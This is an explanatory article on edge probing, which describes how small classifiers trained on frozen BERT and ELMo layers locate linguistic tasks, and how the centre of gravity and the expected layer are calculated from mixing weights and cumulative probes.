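# Edge probing and the expected layer: locating linguistic tasks in the layers of language models

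## Layers, probes and the traditional language-processing pipeline

Edge probing is a method for testing what linguistic information a language model's internal vectors contain. A researcher runs sentences through a trained model, then trains a small classifier to predict a linguistic label, such as "noun phrase" or "subject", from the vectors for one or two spans of a sentence. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the label can be decoded from those vectors. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and applied it to four models. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied it layer by layer to BERT, Google's language model, and summarised the results for each task in a single number, the expected layer. The paper reported that linguistic tasks appear in BERT's layers in roughly the order in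 which older language software carried them out.

### From tokens to vectors

BERT is a transformer, the type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and that most language models now use. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. For each token it looks up a learned vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller original version and 1,024 in the larger. These vectors, called embeddings, form layer 0. Each depends only on its token, so "bank" has the same one in "the bank of the river" as in "the bank raised its rates". BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for the segment of the input it belongs to, but neither contains information about the neighbouring words.

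Context enters in the layers above, each of which has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the current vector of every token, an attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and turns the results into weights that are positive and sum to one. Its output is the average of the values under those weights, up to a final linear map:

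$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A head that gives "river" most of the weight at the position of "bank" copies information about "river" into the vector for "bank". The smaller BERT runs twelve heads in parallel in each layer. The second part of the layer, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

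Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. A residual connection adds the output of each part to its input, so the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $f$ that of the feed-forward network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this equation: the vector at any layer equals the layer 0 embedding plus everything the layers have added since. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that BERT applies after each addition, so for BERT the running sum is a simplification. It does bring out a difficulty for anyone who wants to locate a task in a layer. Information added at layer 3 can travel upward to layer 20, and a probe that finds it at layer 20 cannot tell where it came from.

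Most of the variation in a word's vector nevertheless comes from context. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word across many sentences in BERT and two other models. On average, a single fixed vector per word explained less than 5% of the variance in every layer, and a word's vectors became less similar to each other in higher layers.

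### Reading in both directions

Many language models, including the GPT series, work from left to right. They learn to predict the next token, and attention at each position covers only that position and the ones before it. In "the bank of the river", such a model computes its vector for "bank" at every layer without using "river".

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) let attention run in both directions. This makes next-word prediction trivial, because the model has access to the answer, so they instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them from the rest of the text. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged, because the mask symbol never occurs in the text the model is later used on. They also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another. The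 two original versions, BERT-base and BERT-large, have 12 and 24 layers. The direction of attention matters for a probe that sees only a few tokens of a sentence, because BERT's vector for "bank" can contain evidence from words on either side.

### Probing a frozen model

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. The simplest kind is linear. Given the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ of a token at layer $\ell$, it computes

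$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(\ell)} + b)$$

which is one probability for each possible label. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on sentences that linguists have labelled by hand and then scores the probe on other sentences. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors, meaning vectors that stay the same in every sentence. Within a year others had applied it to the hidden states of translation systems and to image models. It has since become a standard tool: *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntax in language models, analyses 147 studies that use probing.

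The weights of the encoder, the model under study, stay fixed while the probe learns. Developers usually use BERT differently, adding an output layer and continuing to train the whole network on the new task. A good score after such training would show what BERT can learn from labelled examples, but the probing studies are meant to measure what it already learned from filling gaps in plain text. Tenney, Das and Pavlick therefore froze the weights to prevent the encoder from changing its representations to suit the probe.

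A probe's score means little without a comparison. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes to tag parts of speech in news text. The probe reached 96.7% with vectors from the best layer of BERT-large and 90.5% with static word vectors. The gap is small because most words have one usual part of speech, so context adds little. Context helped more with a finer set of labels for each word's syntactic role, where the scores were 94.3% and 71.6%. Edge probing makes this kind of comparison with a lexical baseline, a probe trained only on layer 0, which shows what word identity alone can predict.

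### The traditional pipeline and the eight tasks

Before large pretrained networks, a system for analysing language was typically a chain of separate programs. A tagger assigned a part of speech to each word, and a parser used the tags to work out the grammatical structure. Further programs picked out names of people and places, determined who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to what they referred to. Later programs relied on the output of earlier ones, so a wrong tag could produce a wrong parse, and the later programs could not go back and correct the tag.

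BERT has no such division. Its layers all have the same design, and it isn't trained on labels for parts of speech or pronouns. To test whether similar stages emerge anyway, Tenney, Xia and colleagues put eight labelling tasks into a common form, in which the probe receives one or two spans (runs of consecutive tokens) and predicts a label. Most of the examples below come from their paper.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Example |
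|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The word class of a token | "brand" in "it is a global brand": noun |
| Constituents | The type of phrase a span forms | "is a global brand": verb phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical relation of a word to the word it depends on | "Atmosphere" to "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun": subject |
| Entities | The kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney": organisation |
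| Semantic roles | The part a participant plays in an event | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": agent, the one who pushes |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Obama" and "the former president": yes, in a suitable context |
| Semantic proto-roles | Separate properties of a participant, several of which may hold | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": aware of what she is doing |
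| Relation classification | The real-world relation between two things | "Mary" and "work" in "Mary is walking to work": entity and destination |

Constituents and dependencies describe the same grammar, constituents by grouping words into phrases and dependencies by linking single words. Semantic roles and proto-roles also overlap, since a role is one label from a fixed list and proto-roles split that label into simpler yes-or-no properties.

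These tasks are easier than those of the old programs because the probe is given the correct spans, while a real parser has to find the phrases in a sentence before it can label them. Tenney, Xia and colleagues accept this because they want to isolate single phenomena, and they warn that the scores cannot be compared with those of complete systems. The tasks also draw on different data. Five of the eight use OntoNotes, a large hand-labelled English corpus, while dependencies, proto-roles and relations each come from other collections. A difference between two tasks may therefore be partly due to the texts and labels as well as the linguistic phenomenon.

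### The F1 score

All eight tasks use the same measure, F1. For each example, the probe makes a yes-or-no decision about every possible label. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's "yes" decisions that are right, with recall, the share of the true labels that the probe found.

Suppose a test set contains 100 true labels, and a probe says "yes" 80 times, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

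$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

Papers usually multiply this by 100 and report 67. Accuracy over these decisions would be misleading because, with 20 possible labels and one correct label per example, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but has a recall of zero. Edge probing studies pool the decisions for all labels before computing F1 (micro-averaging), so common labels count for more than rare ones. Because F1 is a ratio of pooled counts, a rise of one point does not mean that the probe gets exactly one more example in every hundred right.

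### What earlier studies found about layers

The idea that lower layers hold simpler linguistic information than higher ones predates the work on BERT. Much of the early evidence came from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a state from each word to the next.

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, examined four recurrent systems, one each trained for parsing, semantic role labelling, translation and language modelling. They used each layer's vector for a word to predict its part of speech and the labels of the phrases one, two and three levels above it in the syntax tree. In the role-labelling system, the best layer rose with the height of the phrase: layer 1 for part of speech, layer 2 for the first phrase, and layer 3 for the two above it.

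The ordering is less clear in the language model, the closest of the four to BERT. All four tasks peak at its second layer, and the order appears only in how much each layer adds. For part of speech, the first layer adds 4.9 percentage points over the embeddings and the second adds 2.7. For the highest phrase label, the first layer adds 4.5 points and the second adds 17.2. Whether a study finds an ordering can therefore depend on whether it looks at the best layer or at the gains from layer to layer, and the expected layer is based on the gains.

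In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) covered more kinds of network: two recurrent models, a six-layer transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network, all trained to predict words in both directions. Part-of-speech tagging worked best at the first layer of the recurrent models, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network. Phrase structure was most readable at the same layer or a higher one. They matched pronouns to nouns without a probe, by choosing the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, after some adjustment for local syntax. At the best layers, which were near the top, this found the right noun 52 to 57% of the time, compared with at most 47% for simple rules based on word order and grammatical number.

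They concluded that the embedding layer, below all the others, encodes word form and little meaning. The evidence is strong for the four-layer recurrent model, whose embeddings solved 74.2% of grammatical analogies (bird is to birds as goat is to goats) but only 11.5% of analogies about meaning, such as those between capitals and countries. The conclusion fits the transformer less well, because its embeddings solved 48.8% of the analogies about meaning.

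Results from one type of network may not hold for another. Liu and colleagues found that the most useful vectors across their tasks came from the first layer in recurrent models but from the middle layers in transformers.

### Presence, ease of extraction and use

A successful probe invites three different conclusions, and the literature has often run them together.

The weakest conclusion to draw from a successful probe is that the information is present in the vector, since some classifier can recover the label from it. Even this is informative when the probe is given only part of a sentence. The layer 0 vector of "bank" doesn't contain enough information to tell which kind of bank the sentence is about, so if a probe can tell from the vector at layer 8, the layers in between have added information from the context. A probe's failure is harder to interpret because, as Liu and colleagues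 point out, the vector may lack the information or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Their own experiments with ELMo, a recurrent model, show that information can be present in a representation without being easy to extract. A linear probe scored 67.5 at predicting the phrase label three levels above a word, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 78.8 on the same frozen model. Some of the information was evidently in a form that a linear probe could not extract, although a larger probe can also learn more of the task by itself, so its score measures the encoder less directly. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) conclude from information-theoretic work that probing should focus on how easily information can be extracted from a representation rather than on how much it contains. Comparisons between layers mostly concern ease of extraction, and Belinkov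 considers such relative claims defensible, but not absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

A probe's score does not show whether the model uses the information. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the model has been trained, and the score does not depend on the model's own predictions. A vector may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it a misuse of probing to claim that a model relies on a property based on a probe alone. To support that claim, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the information from the vectors and checking whether the model's predictions change.

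## How an edge probe works

Edge probing uses the same classifier design for all eight tasks. Tenney and colleagues compared four encoders with several simpler baselines to find out how much of each score came from the word itself and how much from the surrounding sentence.

### Tasks as labelled edges

Take a sentence as a list of tokens $[t_0, t_1, \ldots, t_n]$. A labelled edge is

$$\{s^{(1)},\ s^{(2)},\ L\}, \qquad s^{(k)} = [\,i^{(k)}, j^{(k)})$$

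Each span runs from token $i$ up to, but not including, token $j$, and $L$ is a set of labels from the task's fixed list. In "Atmosphere is always fun", the grammatical link between the first and last words is written as $s^{(1)} = [0,1)$, $s^{(2)} = [3,4)$ and $L = \{\text{subject}\}$.

Edge probing gets its name from treating a full parse of a sentence as a graph whose edges connect words. The method breaks this graph into single edges and predicts the label of each one independently. Tasks that label one stretch of text, such as tagging, use one span instead of two.

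| Task | First span | Second span | Possible labels | Training edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a word | none | 48 | 2.1 million |
| Constituents | a phrase | none | 30 | 1.9 million |
| Dependencies | a word | the word it depends on | 49 | 204,000 |
| Entities | a name | none | 18 | 128,000 |
| Semantic roles | a predicate, usually a verb | a participant | 66 | 599,000 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | a mention | another mention | 2 | 248,000 |
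| Coreference (Winograd) | a pronoun | a possible antecedent | 2 | 1,800 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | a predicate | main word of a participant | 18 | 7,600 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | a predicate | main word of a participant | 20 | 4,900 |
| Relation classification | a mention | another mention | 19 | 6,900 |

$L$ has to be a set because a proto-role edge can have several labels. In "It endorsed the White House strategy", the participant "It" is aware of the event and still exists after it. For coreference, the OntoNotes annotators marked only the expressions that refer to the same thing, so Tenney and colleagues added all the other pairs of mentions as negative examples. They also included a harder coreference set in the style of the Winograd schema, which uses pronouns that grammar alone cannot resolve. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", a reader has to know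 something about entertainers to link "they" to "characters".

The annotations also have to match the encoder's tokens. "Pineapples" is one token in the hand-labelled corpora, but an encoder that works with word pieces may split it in two. The researchers aligned the two versions of each sentence by their characters and widened the span where necessary, so even a part-of-speech edge can cover more than one vector. *Edge Probing Utilities*, the documentation for the project's code, describes a file format with the same structure, in which each text has a list of targets and each target has a first span, an optional second span and its labels. Anyone who converts a dataset into this format can add a task without redesigning the probe.

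### From two spans to a label

Tenney and colleagues illustrate the probe with a semantic role. The first span is the verb "eat", at position 1 of the sentence, and the second is "strawberry ice cream", at positions 2 to 4. The correct label is ARG1, which OntoNotes gives to the participant that undergoes the event, in this case the food.

The frozen encoder processes the whole sentence and produces a vector $e_i$ for each token. Of these, the probe receives only the four that belong to the two spans. It begins by projecting them down to 256 numbers:

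$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} e_i + b^{(k)}, \qquad k = 1, 2$$

The probe multiplies the first span's vectors by the matrix $A^{(1)}$ and the second span's by $A^{(2)}$, so it can extract different information from a verb and from a participant. These projections also give vectors from different encoders the same length. For BERT-large, which has 1,024-number vectors, each projection has about 262,000 trainable parameters.

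"Strawberry ice cream" still consists of three vectors, and the classifier needs one. The probe computes a score $z_i$ for each token, turns the scores within the span into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum:

$$z_i = w^{(k)} \cdot e_i^{(k)}, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{m \in s^{(k)}} \exp(z_m)}, \qquad r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in s^{(k)}} a_i\, e_i^{(k)}$$

If the scores for the three words were 0, 1 and 2, their weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the vector for "cream" would contribute the most. The span "eat" has only one token, which gets a weight of 1.

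This kind of pooling comes from Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*. Their system learned to concentrate the weight on the word that mattered most for coreference, such as "fire" in "a fire in a Bangladeshi garment factory". That word was the grammatical head in 68 to 93% of cases, depending on the length of the phrase, although the system was not trained to find heads. Its classifier also received the vectors at both ends of the span, which came from a recurrent network trained for the task. The edge probe uses neither the end vectors nor a recurrent network. Its weighted sum is the same whatever order the vectors come in, so any information about word order must already be in the vectors.

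The probe then joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a small network with two layers (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), followed by a separate output for every label $c$:

$$h = \mathrm{MLP}\big([\,r^{(1)};\, r^{(2)}\,]\big), \qquad p_c = \sigma(Wh + b)_c$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each output into a probability between 0 and 1. Classifiers for semantic roles more often use a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all labels sum to one, on the assumption that exactly one label is right. Separate sigmoids allow any number of labels to be right, as proto-roles require, and let the researchers break the results down by label.

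Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, where $y_c$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for any other:

$$-\sum_c \big[\, y_c \log p_c + (1 - y_c) \log(1 - p_c) \,\big]$$

Suppose the probe gives ARG1 a probability of 0.8 and ARG0, the label for the one who acts, a probability of 0.3. ARG1 adds $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ to the loss and ARG0 adds $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. Training reduces both terms by adjusting the projections, the pooling scores, the classifier and, if the probe uses several layers, the weights that combine them. The researchers checked each probe on held-out data every 1,000 steps, or every 100 for the small proto-role and Winograd sets. They halved the learning rate after five checks without improvement and stopped training after twenty.

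### Why the probe gets no other words

The probe receives only the vectors within the spans, so any evidence from other words must have reached it through the encoder. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The Met is closing soon", where "The" and "is" show that "Met" is the name of a museum and not the past tense of "meet".

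A conventional tagger would be much harder to interpret, because the tagger itself processes the sentence and could learn to use "The" even with static word vectors. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that restricting a probe's access to context confines the analysis to the context that the representation encodes. Probes that pool the vectors of an entire sentence are also hard to interpret. Tenney and colleagues note that such a probe could succeed by finding the information at the word of interest or by piecing it together from other words.

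Because of this restriction, the context must come from the encoder, but the encoder may not have worked out the label. The vector for "Met" might contain only some information about the preceding "The", and the two-layer classifier could learn that a noun is likely to follow. Tenney and colleagues kept the probe small to limit this, and later work used random labels and description lengths to test how much the probe learns by itself. Longer spans also give the probe some context directly. For example, it can predict that "is a global brand" is a verb phrase because the span contains "is". This is one reason to compare every score with a baseline.

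### What the correct spans give away

The probe doesn't have to find "strawberry ice cream" or decide whether the phrase is connected to "eat". Lee and colleagues measured how much such help improves a complete coreference system. On development data, their system scored 67.7 when it had to find the mentions itself and 85.2 when it was given the correct ones. Only part of the gain came from not having to find where each phrase begins and ends. The list of correct mentions also left out any expression that doesn't refer to the same thing as another expression in the text, so every mention the system received had at least one match. Edge probing gives the probe the same advantage because it takes its mentions from the same OntoNotes annotations.

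For grammar, Liu and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether a dependency links two given words, and another to name the link between two words already known to have one. Edge probing tests only the second task. With vectors from layer 17 of BERT-large, the probes reached 87.5% and 93.9% respectively on the same web corpus that edge probing uses for dependencies. The first score is lower even though guessing would give 50% on that task and far less on the second, which has dozens of possible relations. The first task was also easier than parsing, because each false pair contained one randomly chosen word, while a parser has to reject every wrong word in the sentence.

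Pimentel and colleagues go further, concluding that labelling tasks can hide what an encoder contributes. In English, a dictionary built from the training labels got 86% of part-of-speech tags and 68% of dependency labels right without any neural network. BERT did only slightly better on these two tasks than fastText, a set of static word vectors, and in several languages fastText did better on part-of-speech tagging. They then had their probes predict which word each word depends on. On a measure that rewards high accuracy from simple probes, BERT scored 0.57 on this task in English and fastText scored 0.40.

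A small gain in edge probing may therefore mean that the labels are easy to guess from the words, rather than that the encoder has little information about grammar. This objection is weaker for the dependency results of Tenney and colleagues, who compared BERT with its own layer 0 rather than with fastText and found a gap of about 15 points.

### Three baselines for ELMo

Tenney and colleagues ran their most detailed comparisons on ELMo, a recurrent model with two layers above its word vectors. It combines a forward network trained to predict the next word with a backward network trained to predict the previous word.

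Tenney and colleagues' lexical baseline gives the probe only layer 0, which ELMo computes from the spelling of each word. It averaged an F1 of 75.4 across the tasks, compared with 84.4 for the full model. On semantic roles, the baseline did about equally well on core roles, such as who acts and who is acted upon (73.6), and on non-core roles, such as purpose and cause (75.4). Context added 19.0 points for core roles but only 8.8 for non-core roles. Core roles depend closely on grammar, so they took this as evidence that ELMo encodes syntax better than meaning.

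Relation classification improved by 22.1 points even though it is meant to require an understanding of meaning, but this may not contradict the pattern, because much of the gain seems to come from individual words outside the two spans. Many examples contain a word that suggests the answer, such as "caused" for a cause-and-effect relation, and the lexical baseline has no access to words outside the spans. When the researchers gave it an unordered list of all the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of the gap with full ELMo.

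Context could also help a probe even if the network is untrained. A recurrent network with random weights still carries information from word to word, and a probe may learn to use that information. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had already trained classifiers on networks with random weights, an idea they trace to reservoir computing, where only the final readout is trained. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. Such a matrix, if square, rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so the replaced layers still move information around, but their weights contain nothing learned about language.

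The random encoder clearly beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement. The architecture and the probe alone provided the rest, so a raw gain over layer 0 overstates what ELMo learned about context during training.

Liu and colleagues got a different result with an untrained ELMo. Their linear probes averaged 52.1 on layer 0 and 39.3 on layer 1, so the random layer made the words harder to recover. Probes on a mixture of all layers averaged 54.4, slightly better than layer 0 alone. The two studies used different tasks and probes, and layer 0 was also untrained in Liu and colleagues' study. But Tenney and colleagues also mixed the layers, so their probe could take word identity from layer 0 and any additional information from the random layers.

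The third baseline tests how far the useful context reaches. It runs on layer 0 and replaces the probe's projection with a convolution, which computes each word's new vector from that word and its neighbours. A window of one word on either side closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and two on either side closed 79%.

This result shows how much of the score a probe could get without any long-range context. It doesn't mean that 79% of the contextual information in ELMo is local, because the convolution learned from each task's labels how to use the neighbouring words, while ELMo's weights stayed fixed after pretraining. The wider window did as well as full ELMo on constituents, reached 80 to 90% of its performance on parts of speech, dependencies and core roles, and fell further behind on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles.

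Dependencies between distant words provide better evidence that ELMo encodes long-range information. The scores of the window baselines and the random encoder dropped rapidly as the distance between the words increased. Full ELMo scored only 7 points lower on words eight tokens apart than on adjacent words, even though neither window could cover that distance. The paper includes these baselines only for ELMo, not for BERT.

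### How much context adds in BERT

The averages for the complete models were 78.1 for CoVe (a recurrent encoder trained to translate English into German), 84.4 for both ELMo and GPT, 86.3 for BERT-base and 87.3 for BERT-large. These averages don't isolate the effect of any one design choice, because the models differ in architecture, training task and training text. GPT had learned from books, while the tasks come mostly from news and the web. To test whether this mismatch lowered GPT's score, the researchers trained a copy of it on ELMo's news corpus. The copy scored only 0.15 points higher.

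For BERT-large, the table below compares the lexical baseline with two ways of using the encoder. One joins layer 0 to the top layer, and the other takes a weighted average of all the layers.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 0 and top layer | All layers mixed | Gain of the mix over layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
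| Entities | 91.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 88.2 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.7 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 53.0 | 53.8 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 79.6 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 81.6 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Relation classification | 56.2 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

The size of a gain depends partly on how much error the baseline left. Parts of speech improved by only 8.8 points, but they started at 88.1, so context removed about 74% of the remaining error (100 minus F1). For constituents, the gain of 18.0 points removed about 58%. The proto-role results are weak by both measures, and context removed only 30% of the error in SPR1 and 14% in SPR2. Both sets have only a few thousand training edges, so the probe may have had too little data to extract the information in the representations.

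Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual models improve on word vectors mainly in syntax and less in meaning, using coreference as their example of a semantic task. The ELMo results fit this conclusion, with gains of 8.7 points on OntoNotes coreference and 13.6 on dependencies. The BERT-large results, which they added after first submitting the paper, fit it less well, since coreference gained slightly more than dependencies. Coreference scores also need some caution because most pairs are negative. Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted 78% as negative in their copy of the OntoNotes test set.

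The Winograd result is the least certain. BERT-large's score rises from 53.0 at layer 0, which is close to guessing because half of the pairs are positive, to 61.4. For BERT-large, the researchers averaged five runs, each on a random 80% of the training data. Some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points, compared with ±1 for proto-roles and ±0.5 or less for the other tasks. If the ±6 also applies to the baseline and the errors are independent, the gain of 8.4 points has an uncertainty of about ±8.5, a range that just includes zero. BERT-base rose only from 54.3 to 54.9. BERT-large's gain may be real, but it is weak evidence that the model can resolve pronouns that depend on meaning.

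### Why mixing the layers worked better

On every task in the table, the mixture of all layers scored higher than the combination of layer 0 and the top layer. For constituents the difference was 6.9 points. The average over all tasks rose from 84.2 to 87.3 for BERT-large, from 84.8 to 86.3 for BERT-base, and from 83.2 to 84.4 for GPT. For BERT-large, the mixed vector has 1,024 numbers and the joined one has 2,048, so a larger input cannot explain the gain. BERT-large scored slightly lower than BERT-base when the probe had only layer 0 and the top layer, but higher when it had all the layers.

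Tenney and colleagues suggested that the most relevant information lies in the intermediate layers. Peters and colleagues had found something similar in models trained to predict words. When they trained systems for other tasks on a weighted mixture of layers, the largest weights always fell below the top layer. They proposed that the top layers specialise in predicting words.

Liu and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for BERT-large support this explanation. On web text, a linear probe for parts of speech reached 95.8% accuracy at layer 15 but only 90.8% at the top layer, 24. For naming dependencies, accuracy fell from 93.9% at layer 17 to 87.9% at the top. Mixing all the layers gave 96.1% and 93.6%, close to the best single layer on both tasks. The mixture therefore helps mainly by giving the probe access to the middle layers without the researcher having to choose one in advance.

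The choice of layer can thus matter as much as the choice of model, so it is useful to know where in the network each kind of information is easiest to find. The mixing weights were a first way to measure this, because the probe learns a separate set for each task. Tenney, Das and Pavlick examined these weights for BERT and added a second measurement using a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last.

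## How the expected layer is calculated

Tenney, Das and Pavlick reduce each of these two measurements to an average layer number. The centre of gravity shows which layers the full probe weights most heavily, and the expected layer shows where the scores improve as layers are added. The two averages can differ by many layers for the same task.

### Scalar mixing weights

BERT-large has 25 layers, counting layer 0, so a probe that received all of them side by side would have to process 25,600 numbers per token. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, the paper that introduced ELMo, avoided this problem by adding the layers together in learned proportions. Tenney, Das and Pavlick use the same formula. For token $i$ and task $\tau$, the mixed vector is

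$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau^{(\ell)} = \frac{\exp(a_\tau^{(\ell)})}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} \exp(a_\tau^{(k)})}$$

The probe learns one number $a$ per layer along with its other parameters, and the softmax turns these numbers into positive weights $s$ that sum to one. For BERT-large, the mix adds only 26 parameters (25 values of $a$ and one $\gamma$), compared with about 262,000 in a single projection of the edge probe. The weights are the same for every token in every sentence, so the probe cannot weight the layers differently for easy and hard words.

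The scale factor $\gamma$ adjusts the overall size of the result, because weights that sum to one can only change the proportions of the layers. When Peters and colleagues used only ELMo's top layer and left out $\gamma$, their system for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) scored well below its baseline, and training for semantic roles failed completely. Since $\gamma$ multiplies every layer by the same factor, it doesn't affect how the layers compare.

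The size of the layers' vectors affects the comparison. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's, the first layer contributes twice as much at the same weight. Peters and colleagues noted that ELMo's layers have different distributions, and in some cases normalised each layer before mixing.

### The centre of gravity

Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. They summarise the weights by their average position:

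$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

If a four-layer network has weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15 for layers 0 to 4, its centre of gravity is 0 + 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.25.

Equal weights on all layers give a centre of gravity of $L/2$, which is 12 for BERT-large. A value near 12 can therefore mean that the probe relies on the middle layers or that it uses all layers about equally. Training can also push the value towards the middle if it includes a penalty on large weights, which keeps the mix close to a plain average of the layers. Peters and colleagues sometimes added such a penalty. In their comparison of network types, they needed it to stabilise training on semantic roles, and the weights for that task came out almost constant.

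The residual connections make it possible to work out what a high centre of gravity means. Write $u^{(k)}$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to a token's vector. Apart from layer normalisation, each layer's vector is the layer 0 embedding plus all the additions so far, so the mix (leaving out $\gamma$) is

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} c_k\, u^{(k)}, \qquad c_k = \sum_{\ell=k}^{L} s^{(\ell)}$$

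The addition from layer $k$ is present in layer $k$ and every layer above it, so its share $c_k$ is the sum of those layers' weights. In the example, the shares are 0.90, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15. The shares always add up to the centre of gravity, which is 2.25 here. They never increase from one layer to the next, so the mix always includes at least as much of what layer 3 added as of what layer 20 added. A high centre of gravity therefore means that the probe does better when the mix includes the higher layers' additions, not that it ignores the lower ones.

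Some evidence suggests that the weights agree with other measurements. In the comparison of network types, a parser gave its largest weights to layers at or near those where a linear probe parsed best. But the weights also depend on the classifier. In ELMo-based systems trained by Peters and colleagues, the first recurrent layer received the most weight when the mixed vector entered at the input, strongly so for coreference and question answering. The weights were fairly even when it entered near the output.

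The weights may also have little effect on the score. When Peters and colleagues let the weights vary instead of holding them near a plain average, scores rose by only 0.2 points on each of three tasks. If many weightings work almost equally well, the one that training happens to reach is weak evidence of where the information is. This concern may be smaller for edge probing, because those results came from ELMo, which has only three layers to mix, and from systems large enough to compensate for a poor mix.

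### Cumulative probes

Mixing weights cannot show at which layer a label becomes predictable, because they are parameters of the probe and do not describe a distribution over examples. Tenney, Das and Pavlick give two reasons not to train a separate probe on each layer and compare the scores instead. Several layers may each hold part of the information about a span, so that no single layer is enough. The encoder may also discard information in its higher layers, as Peters and colleagues had observed.

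Tenney, Das and Pavlick instead train a series of cumulative probes. The probe $P^{(\ell)}$ mixes layer 0 up to layer $\ell$ and has no access to anything above:

$$h_i^{(0..\ell)} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} s^{(k)}\, h_i^{(k)}$$

$P^{(0)}$ is the lexical baseline, and $P^{(L)}$ is the full probe that supplies the centre of gravity. Every probe learns its own weights, so BERT-large requires 25 probes for each task. The differential score is the gain from one additional layer:

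$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

The score is the F1 on held-out examples. A positive $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ means that the label is easier to extract when layer $\ell$ is added to a mixture of the layers below it. If layers 3 and 8 are each enough to predict a label, the gain appears at layer 3, and the differential scores do not show whether layer 8 still contains the information.

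Adding a layer sometimes lowers the score, even though the probe could in principle avoid this by giving the new layer a weight close to zero. Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain that a new layer can introduce distracting features, to which the probe overfits. They saw this mainly in the last one or two layers.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) provides evidence that the cumulative design largely prevents such losses. It combined the same mixing formula with a different probe, which predicts how many grammatical links separate two words in a sentence. BERT's average score levelled off around the middle layers and, unlike in earlier work, did not fall afterwards, which the paper attributes to the mixing.

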